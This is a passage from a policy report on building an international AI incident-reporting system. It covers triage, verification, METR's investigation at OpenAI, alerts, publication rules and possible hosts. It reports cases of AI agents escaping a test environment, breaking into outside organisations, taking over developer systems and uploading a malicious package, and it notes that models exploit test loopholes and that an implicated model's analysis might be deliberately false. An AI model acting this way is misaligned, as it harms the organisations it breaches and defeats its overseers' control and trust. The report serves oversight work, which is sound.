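| 20 July | The agents were OpenAI's and had got out of a test | 3 | Escalate |

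The last result depends on what "lost control" means. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control because it was able to shut the agents down. If analysts had accepted this argument, the breach would have remained an alert, because the harm was probably not severe enough to escalate it by the other route. The body should therefore define the term by something it can check, such as whether agents acted outside their approved environment without the developer's knowledge.

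When Gomez and colleagues tried the tests on ten events, they escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. They discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That is a risky reason to drop a case, since the purpose of investigating may be to find out whether AI was involved. A fourth outcome, "hold until answered", would fix this. The trial also provides little evidence about false alarms, because the same team designed the tests and applied them, mostly to events already known to be serious. Researchers have tested WHO's four questions more rigorously.

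A body using these tests should regularly recheck a sample of the reports it discards. If some of the events in those reports turn out to have caused harm abroad, the tests are too strict.

### Checking the facts

The quickest way to verify a report is to ask the developer for more detail, as WHO asks governments about rumoured outbreaks. But companies do not always answer frankly. When the US road safety regulator investigated suspected faults in cars, manufacturers denied the faults or sent confusing replies, and one later recalled its cars for faults it had denied. An AI body should ask for the relevant logs as well as an explanation, and compare the logs with the records of any organisation that an AI agent reached.

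This takes longer, so an urgent warning should go out before it is complete, labelled as unconfirmed. Each case file could record separately whether staff have confirmed the event and whether they have established its cause. Anthropic was right in July that its models had broken into three organisations, but it later changed its explanation of why they had done so. If staff mark nearly every case as confirmed on the developer's word alone, the body isn't really verifying reports.

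### Finding the cause

Some cases need a full investigation, which the body could conduct under legal powers or by invitation. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, uses powers that Congress gave it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by invitation, in which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to study the Hugging Face breach.

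| | NTSB | METR's team at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Law | OpenAI's agreement |
| Scope | The board decides | OpenAI chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions |
| Evidence | The board can demand records and testimony | The team could request data and interview staff, but could not search OpenAI's systems or query the main model involved |
| Time | About a year to agree on the causes of the Washington collision | Six days on site over three visits, and four weeks from arrival to publication |
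| Final text | The board decides | OpenAI could redact anything not already public |

The invitation had advantages. METR's team arrived nine days after OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, and few governments could have assembled a team with the same skills so quickly. OpenAI also shared more as the work went on. It provided about 285 records of agents' work for the first two visits. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 for the third, some of which the team already had.

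However, the limits were serious. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the early signals in May and the agents' later takeover of more of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. Answers to those questions would probably have been the most useful to other developers.

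METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in again. It acknowledges that this affected how it drafted and redacted the report, although it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with legal powers has less reason to worry about this because it depends less on being invited.

The length of the records would also limit any investigator. METR's team relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. This model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately false. An international body could check the work with a different developer's model, but the company under investigation might object to a competitor's system reading its records.

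The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR's team interviewed nine researchers and read most of the relevant records, but it could not run the main model and its questions did not cover training. METR's broader agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers records from outside the period of the incidents. It also allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information.

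An international body is unlikely to get the NTSB's powers, but it could agree on terms of access with developers before the next incident. Developers would sign a standing agreement that lets investigators choose which dates and questions to cover, run the models and set a publication date. National regulators could require developers to sign, and could use their own powers if a company refused to cooperate. The agreement is too weak if investigators keep having to leave out the weeks before an incident.

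### Warning other developers

An alert has to reach everyone who may have the same problem, including testing contractors. An alert sent only to developers could have missed Irregular, which built the tests behind several of the 2026 break-ins. But the more people receive an alert, the more likely it is to leak before they fix the problem. The body could send full details to the teams that need them and a shorter version to everyone else.

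The alert should also include a request for a specific check and a reply. When Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins, it encouraged other labs to review their own records, but it could not require them to say whether they had. An incident body could ask every member to confirm within five working days that its test machines cannot reach the internet. The alert has become a formality if most members acknowledge it without saying what they checked.

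### What to publish

Publishing reports lets outsiders notice what investigators missed. Arnold and Llerena point out that much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from academics, sceptics and employees of AI companies discussing it in public. Publication also helps people judge which developers to trust. But a detailed account of how an agent broke into a system could show attackers how to do the same.

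Software companies often keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it. That works less well for AI models. As *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes, companies can patch security flaws, but unsafe behaviour is a matter of probability and harder to remove from a model. If the body waited for a complete fix, it might never publish. It could instead set a different publication rule for each kind of information.

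| Information | When to publish |
|---|---|
| What kind of task it was, what the agent did in general terms, which safeguards failed and what others should check | Within 30 days |
| The software flaw that the agent used | After the owner fixes it, or after a set period such as 90 days |
| Working attack steps, stolen login details and prompts that defeat safeguards | Never, though approved investigators may see them |

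These rules would preserve most of the public benefit, because other developers can check for a hazard without knowing the exact commands an agent used.

Developers will also want to protect trade secrets, and they disagree about how much that requires. OpenAI cited intellectual property in allowing METR to print only 30 direct quotations from its models' reasoning. Anthropic published the record of its most worrying case so that others could build on its analysis. In that case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package.

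An independent reviewer should therefore read the full text and tell the public whether the redacted parts matter. Anthropic allowed this when METR (2025) reviewed its report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR included a similar statement in its report on OpenAI. The redactions should mostly hide methods of attack rather than a company's mistakes.

### After publication

The body should review each serious case after three months and again after a year, to check whether anyone has found similar events and whether developers have followed the recommendations. Closing a case once the developer has fixed the immediate fault would free staff for new reports, but the body would miss what emerges later. Anthropic, for example, discovered its January break-in only after it had published its first three cases.

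The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarizes a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, warns that reporting rules without enforcement may record incidents faster without preventing them. An international body could not enforce its recommendations, but it could publish how many each developer had accepted, rejected or ignored. If the same hazard keeps appearing in new reports, the follow-up has failed, even if developers say they have accepted the recommendations.

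### Choosing a host

Six kinds of organisation could run the system, and none of them does well on every measure.

| Host | Membership | Technical skill | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel with an incident unit | All UN members, but the US opposes the Panel | Strong in research, with no investigators | Weak, because the Panel's job is to publish | Slow to start, because it needs a new mandate |
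| OECD | Mostly wealthy countries, including the US but not China | Experienced with incident data, but not investigations | Would need new rules for confidential reports | Moderate, because it has staff and a reporting form |
| Network of government AI institutes | Several governments, with China not among the founders | Strongest in testing models | Good where institutes already handle companies' confidential data | Potentially fast |
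| New treaty body | Could include both the US and China | Would have to recruit | As strong as the treaty makes it | Years to set up |
| Industry exchange, such as SAFE | Companies that choose to join | Strong | Good among members, but governments see little | Fast |
| National systems that share data | Countries that sign agreements with each other | Uneven | Strong, because national law can protect reports | Fast where systems exist |

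The UN Panel has the widest reach, but the United States voted against the appointment of its members. If the Panel housed the incident unit, American developers would send sensitive reports to an institution their government rejects. The OECD avoids that problem, but it would probably receive few reports from Chinese developers. It is better suited to maintaining the common form and publishing statistics.

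The government institutes have the most relevant skills, and they have already tested models together. But they may have a conflict of interest, because their own tests can go wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute had to report an incident from its own testing in August. If their network were the host, an institute from another country should investigate such cases.

A new treaty body could in theory include everyone. According to the World Internet Conference, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, so governments can create new AI institutions when they want to. But American developers would probably not send confidential reports to an organisation founded in Shanghai, nor would Chinese developers send theirs to one in Washington. An industry exchange could begin sooner, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance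 behind SAFE when it published its draft.

That leaves national systems that share data as the most practical starting point, with a small secretariat in the network of institutes. Each report would stay with the authority that received it. The secretariat would maintain a list of contacts, match reports of the same event and send alerts. Countries could join when they were ready, so the system could start without a treaty.

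The main obstacle to connecting national reporting systems is that most countries have little in place. In the World Internet Conference study, only about six of the 24 countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, although more than half took part in international bodies and standards work. The study relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential channels between governments, and arrangements that appear stable in public documents may still work badly.

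Which countries take part matters more than how many. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so good reporting systems in those two countries could cover most of the risk, while systems in 20 others might receive few first-hand reports. The two governments are unlikely to exchange anything that reveals what their best models can do, but they could exchange descriptions of hazards without company names, since each would benefit if the other's developers avoided the same mistake.

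The EU receives some reports from American developers under its AI Act. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the Act, which allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. A British or Japanese authority could therefore learn about an American model from the EU. Because the article covers sharing with other countries, an international secretariat might need a separate legal basis to receive the same information. In the US, some state laws restrict what states can share from developers' assessments of internal use.

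Singapore's proposed pilot would be a good place to test the secretariat. Before using real reports, the participating countries could send an invented one through the system and time each step. WHO ran a multinational exercise of this kind for disease outbreaks in April 2026.

### Connecting incident reports to assessments

The incident body should have separate staff from the assessment body, which has to publish its evidence, because the incident body has to keep secrets. Four times a year, the incident body would send assessment authors a summary without company names. The summary would give the number of reports of each kind, the amount of agent activity behind them, which safeguards had failed and what share of staged near misses developers' monitors had caught. Two or three authors with permission to read the underlying reports would check that the summary was fair, much as METR checks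 redactions.

Assessment authors would treat the summary as one more source and say how confident they are in it. METR has shown that this can work on a smaller scale. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed the risk of misalignment in AI agents that developers use internally and documented 44 incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information.

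Missing incident data also weaken assessments. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody yet knew about the January break-in by an early version of the same model. It did not happen in public use, so it does not contradict METR's reasoning, but a reviewer would have wanted to know about it.

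Assessments should also guide incident reporting. Each could end with a short list of behaviours to watch for, described so that developers could recognise them in their logs. The International AI Safety Report, for example, found that models exploit loopholes in tests. It could have turned that finding into a specific request that developers report any agent that looks for outside help when it cannot solve a task. The incident body would then have added this behaviour to its form, and OpenAI's staff would have had a clear reason to report what they saw in May.

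After a year, the incident body would tell the authors how many reports each item had produced. If an item had produced none, the body would use staged near misses to check whether developers' monitors could detect the behaviour. The authors could then drop the item, reword it or ask researchers to study it.

The two bodies would also need each other for harms that have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions" and give the example of psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An incident body could not sensibly issue a weekly alert that such users exist. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which track losses from fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set limit.

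Assessments could estimate the normal rate and recommend what increase should prompt an investigation, though the UN Panel would need a broader mandate to make that recommendation. The incident body would collect the figures from developers and issue a warning if they passed the limit. For instance, a rise from 0.07% to 0.1% in the share of ChatGPT users with these risk factors would mean about 200,000 more people a week. Developers would first have to agree on what to count, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things.
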